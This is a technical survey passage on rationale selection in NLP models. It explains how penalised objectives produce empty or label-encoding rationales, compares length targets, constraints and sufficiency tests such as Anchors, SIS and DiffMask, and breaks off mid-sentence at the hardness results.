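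In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) consider a selector trained jointly with a predictor, with a penalty on selected features. They prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are no more labels than features, the optimal selector never selects more than one feature. The proof is a counting argument. With D features, there are D ways to select a single feature and one way to select none, which is enough to encode each label as a different selection.

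Their proof does not specify which label gets the empty selection, but the penalty is lowest when it is the most common one. If 60% of reviews are negative, a code that selects ∅ for negative reviews and "the" for positive ones has an average penalty of 0.4λ per review and no prediction error. Selecting nothing for any review gives a loss of 0.673, the average error of a predictor that knows only the 60/40 split. The code therefore has the lower total loss until λ reaches 1.68. By the condition for an empty optimum, a fixed predictor with the same default would make ∅ optimal for every review once λ reached 0.916. Between 0.916 and 1.68, no genuine rationale reduces the error enough to offset its penalty, but the code still does, so raising λ is a poor way to eliminate the code.

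Jethani and colleagues saw something similar with images of handwritten digits. They trained a baseline called BASE-X, which penalises selected pixels and learns the selector and predictor jointly. It classified 92.8% of the digits correctly, but for 1s and 7s it selected only a few pixels or none. They then passed the same selections to EVAL-X, a separate model that classified 56.9% correctly. EVAL-X was trained on random subsets of pixels, so it could not have learned to infer the digit from which pixels the selector chose.

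A code explains BASE-X's empty selections for the 1s and 7s much better than a high penalty per pixel does. The penalty weight was 10, and it presumably applied to the share of pixels selected, so each of the 784 pixels added about 0.013 to the penalty. With ten equally likely digits, the error with no pixels selected is only log 10, or 2.303, so selecting up to 180 pixels could still be worthwhile if they identified the digit. If the weight had applied to each pixel instead, selecting nothing would have been optimal for every image, even at a weight of 5. Yet at that weight REAL-X, the paper's own method, selected pixels along entire digits.

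An independent evaluator detects only part of a code like the one for reviews. It would reject "the" as a rationale for positive, since the word is not evidence for either label. But if the evaluator's own default is negative, it correctly accepts the empty rationale for negative, because that label needs no words. Yu and colleagues propose requiring comprehensiveness. An empty rationale fails this requirement whenever the text predicts the label, because all the evidence is then outside the rationale. The requirement detects the code, but it also rejects every empty rationale that merely reflects the default.

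In any experiment with empty rationales, it would be informative to compare the share of empty rationales in each class. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* used a similar comparison to deal with degeneration, discarding versions of the model whose rationales sat in clearly different positions for the two classes. If nearly all the empty rationales are in one class and accuracy is high in both, the selector may be signalling the class. If they occur in both classes and the predictor gives all of those texts the same label, signalling is unlikely, and a high penalty on selecting words or a failure of training is a more likely explanation.

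### Uninformative words in pre-trained models

A rationale made up of commas and articles is harder to spot than one with no words. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how often such rationales occur when BERT replaces the smaller networks of the Lei model. They count a "rationalization failure" when the predicted label is correct, the rationale contains at most a given share of the words that humans marked, and at least a given share of the rationale consists of punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions.

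On reviews of the smell of beers, the failure rate depends heavily on the thresholds. When a failure means that at most 30% of the marked words are found and at least 30% of the rationale is meaningless, 69.75% of the test texts are failures. With thresholds of 20% and 50%, 12.40% are. The stricter figure is more convincing because ordinary English is full of words that count as meaningless. In one of the paper's example reviews, 10 of the 22 tokens in the sentence about the smell are in the listed categories. A person would mark that sentence as the rationale, but it would count as 45% meaningless, which is above the 30% threshold.

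None of these failures is an empty rationale. The third condition divides by the length of the rationale, so it is undefined when the length is zero. The training objective also discourages empty selections, because its length term is the absolute difference between the selected share and a target, here 20%, and so penalises selecting too little as much as selecting too much. The selector therefore has to select about a fifth of the review, even if the words are uninformative, and the predictor reached 82% accuracy on the selected words. Had Yuan and colleagues penalised only excess length, as Jain and colleagues did, some of those commas and articles might have been empty rationales instead, so a minimum length can hide the problem without solving it.

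Their explanation for the failures may also bear on the earlier collapse. In BERT and two similar models, they found that the word vectors in a sentence are much more alike in the final layer than in earlier layers. They argue that this makes it hard for a selector using the final layer to separate relevant words from irrelevant ones. When they moved the selection to the middle layers and made several other changes, agreement with human rationales for smell rose from an F1 of 32.0 to 64.0. The selector in Jain and colleagues' version of the Lei model also used the output of a pre-trained transformer, and it selected or rejected each word separately. If the vectors for all the words are nearly the same, the selector will give the words nearly the same probability of selection, and either all of them or none will pass the threshold.

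## Ways to prevent empty rationales while keeping a soft objective

A method can keep a soft objective and still make empty rationales rarer by changing the terms it adds to the prediction error. Most of these changes set a length for the rationale, and others penalise evidence left outside it. Preventing empty rationales is easier than ensuring sufficient ones, since a rationale containing only a comma isn't empty but is rarely sufficient.

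### A target share of the words

Many systems with a selector and a predictor penalise the distance between the share of the text they select and a target share s. For a text of n words, they add

λ₁ · | |S|/n − s | + λ₂ · (number of switches).

Liu and colleagues call these the most widely used constraints and credit them to a 2020 paper by Shiyu Chang and colleagues. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two terms.

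Each extra word lowers the penalty by λ₁/n until the rationale reaches the target length, and raises it by the same amount after that. Below the target, a word can therefore be worth selecting even if it gives the predictor no information. The penalty is λ₁s for an empty rationale and zero for one of exactly the target length. Without the switch term, ∅ can therefore be optimal only if every selection of the target length makes the label less probable than it is with no words selected.

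The switch term weakens this guarantee. An empty rationale has no switches, so it can still score best if λ₂ is larger than λ₁s. With λ₁ = 1 and a target of s = 20%, this can happen when λ₂ is above 0.2.

A length target does not guarantee sufficiency. In the "not bad" example, the probability of positive is 0.40 with no words, 0.45 with the best single word and 0.95 with the best pair. Suppose the review has ten words, the target is 10%, and there is no switch term. The single word meets the target exactly, so its total is 0.799 whatever λ₁ is, while the pair's total is 0.051 plus 0.1λ₁. Once λ₁ exceeds about 7.5, the single word is optimal. The rationale is then no longer empty, but it is still insufficient because the model predicts negative from it.

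The formula applies to one text at a time. If an implementation averages the selected share over a batch before comparing it with s, a rationale of twice the target length offsets an empty one, and even the guarantee against emptiness holds only on average.

### Priors and constraints on the selection rate

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, set the length through a prior probability π that any given sentence belongs to the rationale. (They select whole sentences, not words.) The selector gives sentence j a probability θ_j, and training minimises

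E[−log p(y|x_S)] + β Σ_j KL(θ_j‖π).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π)), which is zero when θ = π.

This does not prevent a selector that makes definite choices from selecting nothing. With π = 0.2, a sentence that the selector certainly includes adds log(1/0.2) = 1.609, and one that it certainly excludes adds log(1/0.8) = 0.223, so including a sentence adds 1.386 more than excluding it. For definite choices, the prior is therefore the familiar penalty per unit of text plus a constant, with λ = β log((1 − π)/π). Paranjape and colleagues set β to 1, which makes the penalty 1.386 per sentence. If the label's default probability is 0.5, the error with no sentences is only 0.693. Including even one sentence would add more penalty than it could remove in error, so selecting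 nothing is the best definite choice for every text.

The selector escapes by staying uncertain. Randomness never improves the ordinary penalised objective, but here the penalty itself rises with certainty. If including a sentence would lower the expected error by g, its best probability satisfies

log(θ/(1 − θ)) = log(π/(1 − π)) + g/β.

A useless sentence keeps its prior selection probability of 0.2, and one that lowers the error by 0.693 gets only 0.33. A selector that keeps or drops each sentence according to which is more likely would drop both. If all ten sentences of a text have a probability of 0.2, a random draw selects none of them 11% of the time.

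At test time, Paranjape and colleagues prevent empty rationales by ranking the sentences in each text and selecting the top share π. This may not work for very short texts. If π is 20%, a four-sentence text is allotted 0.8 of a sentence, so whether its rationale is empty depends on rounding.

In samples from the trained selectors, the prior kept the average selected share within two percentage points of the target on all five datasets. A selector trained with a penalty that applies only above the target, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments, fell short by 2 to 16 points. The largest gap was on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, where the target was 20%, the prior gave 22%, and the one-sided penalty gave 4%. These texts had at most 25 sentences after truncation, so 4% is about one sentence on average. The variance was 0.84, which would be hard to reach without many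 empty selections.

Meeting the target did not preserve all the predictions. On film reviews, the model with the prior used 40% of the sentences and had a label F1 of 84.0, compared with 91.0 for a model that read the full text. The gap doesn't show how many individual rationales were insufficient, because it compares two different models scored on the correct label. However, the prior doesn't require any rationale to be sufficient.

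When Paranjape and colleagues also learned the target π during training, the one-sided penalty led to selections of 98% to 99% of the text, because raising π removes the penalty. Their own objective needed an extra penalty on π to avoid the same result. With that extra penalty, the model selected 45% of the text on film reviews and 14% on FEVER, so a penalty weight again determined the length.

Bastings and colleagues state the target as a constraint. Their selector has a probability of giving each word a value of exactly zero, so they can calculate the expected selected share R without sampling:

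R = (1/n) Σ_i [1 − P(word i gets zero)].

They would ideally solve the constrained problem R = r directly, but they consider that very challenging in practice, so they use the self-adjusting λ instead. Since the target applies only to R, individual rationales can still be empty. They can also be insufficient, because the constraint doesn't include the label's probability. On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, their model needed about 40% of the words to match the validation accuracy of a full-text model, but a lower target can be set just as easily.

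*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) makes the general case for constraints over penalties, though it deals with removing parts of neural networks, not words. A limit of 30% is easier to interpret than a penalty weight of 0.001. In one experiment with an image classifier, more than 80% of the network's gates stayed active as the penalty weight rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the share dropped abruptly below 40%. With a constraint, the network reached the requested share across a wide range of targets.

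They also point out that some rationale lengths can't be reached with any penalty weight. In the "not bad" example, no penalty per word makes the single word optimal. The constraint |S| ≤ 1 does, because the single word makes the label more probable than ∅ does. More generally, if the only constraint is an upper limit on length, ∅ is optimal only if no permitted set makes the label more probable than ∅ does. But the single word is still insufficient in this example, so the constraint gives better control over length when sufficiency is what needs controlling.

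Training with a constraint could also produce empty rationales. The weight on the constraint grows while a network exceeds its limit, and it keeps pushing the network towards fewer active parts after the limit is met. Gallego-Posada and colleagues therefore reset the weight to zero as soon as the network satisfies the constraint. Bastings and colleagues describe no such reset, so the share of text their model selects could stay below the target until the weight falls enough to correct it.

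### A fixed number of words

The most direct way to prevent an empty rationale is to require it to contain exactly k words. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does this with the LimitedInk model, which minimises prediction error subject to |S| = k. To keep the selection trainable, the model combines k random draws, each of which selects approximately one word. Two draws can select the same word, so the rationale may have fewer than k words.

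A further term corrects for this. It sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and measures their distance from n − k zeros followed by k ones. For a mask of only zeros and ones, that distance is | |S| − k |, which is the length-target penalty counted in words. Even if that term fails, k draws should select at least one word whenever k is at least 1. The budget therefore guarantees a non-empty rationale by design, but not a sufficient one, because the best k words may be too few.

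Shen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five rationale lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text. The models predicted labels best at 50% on three of the five datasets, at 40% on FEVER and at 30% on BoolQ.

They then showed crowd workers rationales from 100 correctly classified film reviews and asked them to guess the sentiment from the visible words. At 10% of the text, the workers were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's words and 63% of the time with randomly chosen ones. At 40%, their F1 was about 0.80 with LimitedInk's words and 0.70 with random ones. Human accuracy does not measure whether a rationale is sufficient for the model, but the result at 10% shows that a non-empty rationale can be no more useful to a reader than random words.

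The study may have included empty rationales. Shen and colleagues coded the answer "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 2, and report a mean of 1.24 and a standard deviation of 0.71 for LimitedInk. Answers of only 1 and 2 can't vary that much. The form's one other option was that the text was empty because of data-processing errors. If they coded that option as 0, workers chose it about 16% of the time for LimitedInk and 4% of the time for random words. This is an inference from two summary figures, and some workers may have chosen the option to indicate that the visible words were useless. Still, researchers who set a fixed budget in the training objective also need to count the words that readers receive.

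### Penalising the evidence left out

MaRC, the method of Brinner and Zarrieß, has no target length. It explains a finished classifier by optimising a mask for each text, with a value between 0 and 1 for how much of each word to keep. Padding replaces the rest. For a mask of only zeros and ones, and with S̄ for the words outside the rationale, the method minimises

−log p(y|x_S) + log p(y|x_S̄) + α(|S|/n)²

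plus a term that favours similar mask values for neighbouring words. The second part, the complement term, is high when the words left out still support the label.

If the mask is empty, S̄ is the whole input, and the objective equals G = log p(y|x) − log p(y|x_∅), the amount by which the full text raises the label's log probability above its default. If the mask keeps everything, the first two terms swap values and the objective is α − G. An empty mask therefore can't be optimal when α < 2G. Without the complement term, this comparison rules out an empty mask only when α < G.

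In the ten-word version of the "not bad" review, suppose "not" and "bad" each give 0.45 alone, the other eight words are neutral, and the full text gives 0.95. The values without the smoothness term are as follows.

| Words kept | p(positive) from kept words | p(positive) from the rest | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.865 |
| one of the pair | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.01α |
| the pair | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.04α − 0.865 |
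| all ten | 0.95 | 0.40 | α − 0.865 |

The pair is optimal until α reaches 28.8. From 28.8 to 86.5, the optimum is a single word, which is insufficient, and above 86.5 it is the empty mask. Without the complement term, the empty mask would be optimal from 21.6. The term therefore makes an empty rationale much less likely but still possible, and in part of the range where it prevents one, the optimum is an insufficient rationale.

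The squared length penalty also helps. The first word selected from a 100-word text adds only α/10,000 to the penalty, so even a weak word can be worth keeping. The smoothness term helps less, since empty and full masks are both perfectly smooth.

The complement term can also favor an insufficient rationale, because it has no lower limit. Suppose a review contains strong evidence on both sides. One set of words gives the label a probability of 0.30, and the remaining words give it 0.001. Another set gives it 0.95, and the remaining words give it 0.05. Before the length penalty, the objective is −5.7 for the first set and −2.9 for the second. Lower is better, so the objective prefers the insufficient set. The method guarantees neither a non-empty rationale nor a sufficient one, though for most texts a moderate α should give both.

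Brinner and Zarrieß tested the complement term by removing it. Without it, keeping only the top-ranked words of a film review lowered the label's probability by an average of 0.052, up from 0.028, and deleting those words lowered it by 0.304, down from 0.518. The term evidently helps the mask cover more of the evidence. But these scores are averaged over 19 fixed lengths, from 5% to 95% of the words, so they can't reveal an empty mask. To turn mask values into a definite selection, they train a separate model to predict what percentage of words to keep, so whether the final rationale is empty also depends on that model. Optimising one mask for BERT can take two to three minutes.

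### Training a network to give sufficient rationales

Bassan and colleagues, who prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is intractable in general, train a network to produce a sufficient set along with its prediction. The network reads the full text and gives a label and a score between 0 and 1 for each word. Words that score at least 0.5 form the rationale. The network then reads the text a second time with the other words replaced. This method, sufficient subset training, minimises

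L_prediction + L_faithfulness + ξ · L_size.

The prediction loss is the usual error on the correct label. The faithfulness loss is −log p(ŷ|x_S), where ŷ is the label the network predicted on its first pass. This loss also has a weight, which is 1 in the paper's image experiments. The size loss is the sum of the word scores.

The faithfulness loss targets the right property, but it is still a soft term. Each selected word adds at least 0.5ξ to the loss, while the size penalty for an empty rationale can be zero. So with the network's predictions held fixed, the empty rationale ∅ is optimal once ξ is at least twice the highest gain per word. This is the same as the earlier condition on λ, except for the factor of two.

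Bassan and colleagues varied ξ on images of digits and found that larger values gave smaller subsets, which preserved the prediction less often. They expect the same trade-off for text.

With mask tokens, the selections preserved 98.05% of predictions on IMDB film reviews using 28.96% of the words, and 95.88% on SNLI sentence pairs using 39%. Accuracy on the full text fell by less than one percentage point in both tasks. This is the strongest evidence of sufficiency among the soft methods here because it counts preserved predictions directly, though about 2% of the rationales on IMDB and 4% on SNLI still failed to preserve the prediction.

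A network that always selected nothing would do far worse, because it would give every masked text the same label. If its predictions on the full texts were evenly split among the classes, it would preserve half of them on IMDB and a third on SNLI. But 98% sufficiency doesn't rule out empty rationales for one class. If the network labeled a fully masked review negative, it could select nothing for negative reviews and 58% of the words for positive ones, and still average 29%. Bassan and colleagues don't report how many rationales were empty.

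They also don't test whether the selection encodes the label, which seems possible because one network both makes the selection and predicts the label. When they replaced unselected pixels with random values, keeping 0.65% of an image, or about five pixels, preserved 99.11% of the digit predictions. Five pixels give little evidence about a handwritten digit, but their positions could easily encode one of ten labels.

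SIS, an existing method that searches for a sufficient subset of words after training, was almost as reliable as the trained network on IMDB and more concise, preserving 97.89% of predictions with 22.57% of the words. However, it took about 15 seconds per review, against roughly a thousandth of a second for the network. On SNLI, SIS selected 12.74% of the words but preserved only 49.29% of predictions. Some of this difference may come from the classifiers rather than the choice of words, because SIS explained ordinary classifiers that had not been trained on masked text.

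### Too many words for some texts, too few for others

Sufficient subset training at least lets the rationale's length vary with how many words each prediction requires. A length target can prevent empty rationales, either on average or for every text, but it mostly doesn't adjust for this, so the same number of words can be too many for one text and too few for another.

A fixed budget of ten words can cause a different problem in each of three 100-word reviews. In the first, "superb" is sufficient, so the rationale includes nine words that the prediction doesn't need, and a reader can't tell which of the ten mattered. In the second, the model needs 20 words to predict the right label, so the rationale is insufficient. In the third, the model predicts the label by default, without seeing any of the review. An empty rationale would be accurate, but the budget forces the method to present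 ten words as the explanation.

A softer target reduces the problem. The rationale can grow past the target when another word raises the label's log probability by more than λ₁/n, and can stay below it when another word would lower that log probability by more than λ₁/n. But while the rationale is below the target, adding a word with no effect still improves the objective.

The right target is also unclear. Brinner and Zarrieß note that one set of human annotations for film reviews marks 7.2% of the words on average, while a later, more comprehensive set marks 31.4%. Paranjape and colleagues used 40% of the sentences for film reviews. Selectors trained to match 7.2% and 31.4% would give rationales of very different lengths for the same review, even if "superb" were enough for both predictors.

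## What changes when sufficiency is required

A length target controls how many words a rationale has, but not whether those words are enough. Vafa and colleagues do the reverse. They require sufficiency and let the rationale be as long as that takes:

minimise |S| subject to p(y|x_S) ≥ p(y′|x_S) for every other label y′.

This hard constraint has no weight λ to choose, and brevity can't compensate for a failure to predict the label. In the "not bad" review, the rationale is both words, since the model predicts negative from anything shorter. If a prediction depends on 20 words that have no effect until all of them are present, the rationale is all 20. Several sets may tie for the smallest size, and Vafa and colleagues accept any of them.

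### Whether a sufficient set exists

The full input is always sufficient for the model's own prediction, but it may not be for another label. Vafa and colleagues argue that their search always ends because in the worst case it selects the full context, but this requires the model to predict the target word from the full context. When they tested GPT-2 on word pairs such as countries and capitals, they ensured this by keeping only examples that the model completed correctly. But in a German–English translation test, they explained the words of a reference translation. Wherever the model would have preferred a different word, even the full context is insufficient.

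The same difficulty arises when a language model samples each word according to its probability. Suppose the full context gives "bark" a probability of 0.41 and "howl" 0.20, and the model samples "howl". There may be no part of the context that makes "howl" the most probable word. If there is one, it leaves out whatever made "bark" more likely, so it is weak evidence of how the model treated the full context.

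Extra conditions can also rule out every solution, and *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) uses this to test for bias. The paper calls a set of words sufficient if no allowed change to the other words alters the prediction. Suppose a film review names the director, and the rationale must not include that name. The largest permitted set is then every other word. If that set is insufficient, so is every smaller one, because smaller sets leave more words free to change. The problem therefore has no solution exactly when changing the name alone can alter the prediction.

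### Whether the soft problem is the same problem

Vafa and colleagues describe the penalised objective as "identical" to the hard problem apart from its soft constraint. A small change to the "not bad" example shows that this is too strong. Suppose the best single word now gives positive a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.45, while no words still give 0.40 and the best pair 0.95, and further words add nothing. With two labels, 0.52 is enough, so the hard problem returns the single word. The penalised objective has these values:

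| Price λ | No words | Best single word | Best pair | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.916 | 0.754 | 0.251 | pair |
| 0.2 | 0.916 | 0.854 | 0.451 | pair |
| 0.4325 | 0.916 | 1.086 | 0.916 | tie between pair and no words |
| 0.5 | 0.916 | 1.154 | 1.051 | no words |

No value of λ returns the single word, because it beats the empty set only when λ is below 0.262 and beats the pair only when λ is above 0.603. As λ rises, the optimum therefore jumps from two words to none at 0.4325. At λ = 0.2, the soft answer is longer than the hard one. The prediction is already positive without the second word, but the soft objective still rewards confidence, and adding that word raises the log probability by 0.603, about three times the penalty for including it.

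*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives the general reason. On a plot of error against number of words, a fixed penalty can reach only points on the lower convex envelope, the shape of a string pulled tight against the points from below. Here the straight line from no words to the pair is at an error of 0.484 at one word, and the single word's error of 0.654 is above it. To be optimal at any λ, that word would have to give positive a probability of at least 0.616, the geometric mean of 0.40 and 0.95. A word that gives positive a probability of at least 0.50 but below 0.616 is sufficient, but the soft problem never selects it.

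With two labels, the two problems can disagree in only two ways. If the soft optimum is sufficient, it is at least as long as the hard answer, which is the shortest sufficient rationale. If the soft optimum is insufficient, it must be shorter, since otherwise the hard answer would have a lower error without using more words.

With three labels, the soft optimum can be longer than the hard one and still be insufficient. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.20 with no words. One word raises it to 0.35, ahead of rivals at 0.33 and 0.32. A second word raises it to 0.45 but lifts one rival to 0.50. At λ = 0.1, the penalised objective is 1.150 for one word and 0.999 for two. The pair has the lower value, so it is the soft optimum, but the model predicts the wrong label from it. The hard problem returns the single word. The soft objective rewards a higher probability for the correct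 label even when a rival gains more.

Not every penalty has these problems. One could penalise only the shortfall, which is the log of the ratio of the strongest rival's probability to the label's, or zero if the label is ahead. In the two-label example, the shortfall is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.405 for no words and zero for both the single word and the pair, so the single word is optimal at any λ between 0 and 0.405. This penalty never selects more words than the hard constraint, because a sufficient set is penalised only for its length. It can still return an insufficient or empty rationale if λ is too high. The gap between the soft and hard problems therefore comes partly from the logarithmic error and partly from softness itself.

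### A bare majority is a weak test

The single word in that example passes with a probability of 0.52, while the full text presumably gives about 0.95. A reader who sees only that word may think it determined the prediction, though it barely raised the probability above 0.5. The pair the soft objective selects at λ = 0.2 is arguably the better explanation.

The cut-off is also abrupt. A rationale that gives the predicted word a probability of 0.51 can pass while one that gives it 0.49 fails. With a large vocabulary, the most probable next word may have a probability of only 0.04. If the full context gave that word a probability of 0.90, the rationale would reproduce the model's choice but lose nearly all of its confidence.

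One argument for the bare-majority test is that it matches how people often use a classifier. If a system acts only on the most probable label, any set that preserves that label also preserves the action. The test also needs no cut-off beyond the model's own ranking of the labels. Stricter tests require someone to choose a threshold, and the length of the rationale depends on that choice.

### Requiring a minimum probability

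The simplest stricter test requires f, the model's score for the decision, to reach a threshold τ. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for the smallest set S with f(x_S) ≥ τ. This is the SIS method that Bassan and colleagues compared with their trained network. For handwritten digits, f was the probability of a digit and τ was 0.7. For beer aroma, f was a predicted rating and τ was 0.85. A predicted rating has no competing labels, so without a threshold there would be no decision to preserve.

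At τ = 0.7, the single word in the example fails and the pair passes. This threshold requires the error, −log p(y|x_S), to be at most 0.357. The penalised objective penalises the same error, so it is closer to this problem than to the majority test. The two can still select different rationales. With two labels, a threshold of 0.5 selects the single word, which the penalised objective does not select for any λ.

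A threshold also changes which predictions have an explanation. If a model labels a review positive with probability 0.65, even the full text falls short of the threshold τ = 0.7. Carter and colleagues apply their method only to inputs whose full score reaches the threshold, which guarantees that a sufficient set exists.

Carter and colleagues' beer-review experiment shows how requiring sufficiency affects other explanation methods. They ranked words by importance using LIME and integrated gradients (which scores words by how the model's output responds to them), then built rationales from each ranking in two ways. When they took as many top-ranked words as their own method used, the scores often fell far below the threshold. When they kept adding words until the score reached the threshold, the rationales became much longer. Fixing the length had hidden differences in how well the rankings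 supported the prediction, and the hard constraint made them visible as differences in length.

Carter and colleagues also account for redundant evidence. After finding one sufficient set, they remove its words and look for another among the rest, repeating this until the remaining words no longer reach the threshold. For one enthusiastic beer review, this gave three separate sets for the aroma prediction. The collection is therefore comprehensive, even though each set is short.

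### Requiring the label to survive replacements

One can also require the same label across many versions of the text, instead of a high probability. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) keep the selected features fixed, sample the rest, and define precision as the share of samples that get the original label. They look for the shortest rule whose precision is at least 1 − ε, where ε is usually 0.05.

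*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses "This movie is not bad" as its running example. The method keeps "not" and "bad" and replaces other words with random ones of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. If at least 95% of the resulting sentences are still classified as positive, the two words form an anchor. This share, called precision, can only be estimated from samples, so the requirement holds only with high probability. The 2018 version also aims for high coverage, the share of sampled texts to which the rule applies, instead of a short rule. Short rules usually have high coverage, but a rule with two common words may apply to more texts than a rule with one rare word.

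A rule that fixes every word is always an anchor because it leaves nothing to sample. Seldon's *Anchors*, the documentation for a software implementation, explains that a rule fixing every feature in a table of data may not be an anchor. The software groups numbers such as ages into ranges, so the numbers can still vary within the fixed ranges, and the prediction may vary with them. If no rule is precise enough, the software returns the best one anyway.

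Precision measures how often the model's prediction stays the same across sampled sentences, regardless of its confidence. A model that gives positive a probability of 0.51 in every sample has a precision of 1. Precision can also disagree with the average probability. Suppose the model gives positive a probability of 0.55 in 60% of the samples and 0.05 in the rest. It classifies most samples as positive, but the average probability is 0.35, so a test on the average would reject the rationale.

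The requirement is especially hard to meet near a decision boundary. In one of the 2018 examples, a model predicts with probability 0.57 that a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The anchor needs nine of the person's 12 features because almost any change to them alters the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that such a long rule gives little insight beyond showing that the case is near the boundary.

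In a user study, 26 students predicted a model's behaviour on new cases after seeing anchors or LIME explanations, and could answer "I don't know". On the income data, students who had seen one anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, compared with 68.3% for one LIME explanation. But they made predictions in only 43.1% of cases, compared with 89.2% with LIME. After two explanations, accuracy was 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. On two image-question tasks, accuracy after one explanation was 93.0% and 98.9% with anchors, and 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. Requiring sufficiency seems to help people recognise when an explanation applies, though anchors did not always lead to higher accuracy.

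### Requiring the same output distribution

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, compare the model's whole output before and after masking. Their method, DiffMask, minimises the number of words kept, subject to

D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x_S)) ≤ m.

D is a divergence between the two distributions, and m is the largest value allowed. If the full text gives a probability of 0.95 and the single word gives 0.52, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.459, so a limit of m = 0.1 would rule out the single word.

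This bound is not simply a stricter version of the majority test. The following made-up cases have two labels and explain the model's prediction on the full text:

| Label's probability on full text | On rationale | Same label? | At least 0.7? | Divergence at most 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.52 | yes | no | no |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.52 | 0.49 | no | no | yes |

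In the second case, the rationale makes the model far more certain than the full text did, perhaps because it leaves out all the contrary evidence. Such a rationale meets a threshold but violates a divergence bound. In the last case, the rationale flips the label but still satisfies the bound, a weakness the bound shares with the ERASER score. Preserving both the model's decision and its level of uncertainty requires both conditions.

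DiffMask also shows that a method can state a hard constraint without enforcing it on every input. Because the constrained problem is intractable, De Cao and colleagues instead penalize the divergence, adjusting the penalty's weight during training. On a question-answering task, the method could mask more than 95% of the tokens and still keep the original prediction over 90% of the time. That is a good rate for so few tokens, but an enforced hard constraint on the label would allow no exceptions.

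Stricter limits on the output do not solve every problem with sufficiency. De Cao and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. It was right over 99% of the time, so it must have counted both digits. But an exact search for the smallest sufficient set always found a single digit that preserved the answer. A lone 8 does outnumber zero 1s, and if the network gives that answer a high probability, as it may well do, a higher threshold would change nothing. In question answering, the search also kept the answer and discarded the question, because a model given only the answer has little else to choose.

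De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. A word may be unnecessary once the outcome is known, even though the model used it to reach that outcome. DiffMask counters this bias by training one small network, across many inputs, to decide from the model's internal states which words it can drop. When De Cao and colleagues instead optimised the mask separately for each input, the results resembled those of the exact search, so the improvement came from the shared network, not the divergence bound.

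### Baseline, probabilistic and robust sufficiency

All these tests also depend on what takes the place of the missing words. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sufficiency on this basis, each requiring the model to give the same label as on the full input:

- **Baseline sufficiency:** the label stays the same when fixed values, such as mask tokens, replace the words outside S.
- **Probabilistic sufficiency:** the label stays the same with a probability of at least 1 − δ when one draws the words outside S from a given distribution.
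- **Robust sufficiency:** the label stays the same for every replacement within a given range around the original input.

Anchors have probabilistic sufficiency, whereas La Malfa and colleagues require robust sufficiency, which they define using the vectors that represent words inside a network. In one version, the vector of each word outside S can move by up to a distance ε. In another, it can move anywhere in the smallest box that contains the vectors of the k most similar words.

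"This movie is not bad" shows how the three kinds can disagree. Suppose a model has the following responses, which are invented for illustration.

| Words kept | Mask tokens elsewhere | Random words elsewhere | Tiny changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | positive | positive half the time | always positive |
| "bad" | negative | mostly negative | always positive |
| "not", "bad" | positive | positive 97% of the time | always positive |

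"Not" alone has baseline sufficiency because the model happens to lean positive when the other words are replaced with mask tokens. It fails the probabilistic test because random replacements can produce "not good" as easily as "not awful". "Bad" alone fails both the baseline and probabilistic tests, but it has robust sufficiency because a tiny change to "not" leaves it close to its original meaning. When only small changes are allowed, robust sufficiency can be the easiest of the three to satisfy, even though it sounds like the strictest.

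Sufficiency can be nearly impossible to achieve when the words outside the rationale can vary over a larger range. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", La Malfa and colleagues found that at ε = 0.1 the smallest robust rationale was all ten words. A phrase like "gorgeously elaborate" might well be sufficient if mask tokens replaced the other words, but it isn't here. They warn that allowing unlimited changes would give the same trivial result for most texts.

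Robust sufficiency implies probabilistic sufficiency if every text that could be sampled lies within the permitted range. La Malfa and colleagues prove that the precision is then exactly 1. But precision estimated from samples does not guarantee robust sufficiency, and they found that anchors often fail the robust test. Their method can repair an anchor by finding the smallest set of extra words that makes it robust.

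Bassan and colleagues measured how often rationales from existing methods pass each test. On IMDB film reviews, anchors passed in 89.1% of cases when random words filled the gaps, but in only 39.6% when mask tokens did. SIS rationales, which almost always pass with mask tokens, also passed in 89.0% of cases with random words. They were about 20 times as long as the anchors, which may partly explain why anchors did so much worse with mask tokens. On SNLI sentence pairs, anchors did slightly better with mask tokens (40.2%) than with random words (35.2%), so which test is harder depends on the task.

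## Searching for the smallest sufficient rationale

A rationale selection method needs both a test of sufficiency and a way to find the shortest set of words that passes it. Testing all 2^n subsets of an n-word text quickly becomes infeasible as n grows, and testing the shortest subsets first helps only when the smallest sufficient set is very short. A 50-word context has about 18 million subsets of six words or fewer, and each test takes a separate run of the model.

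### What the hardness theorems rule out

A cleverer search might skip most of those subsets, but Bassan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find the smallest sufficient set for every neural network, unless some widely believed conjectures about computation are false. The difficulty depends on the kind of sufficiency:

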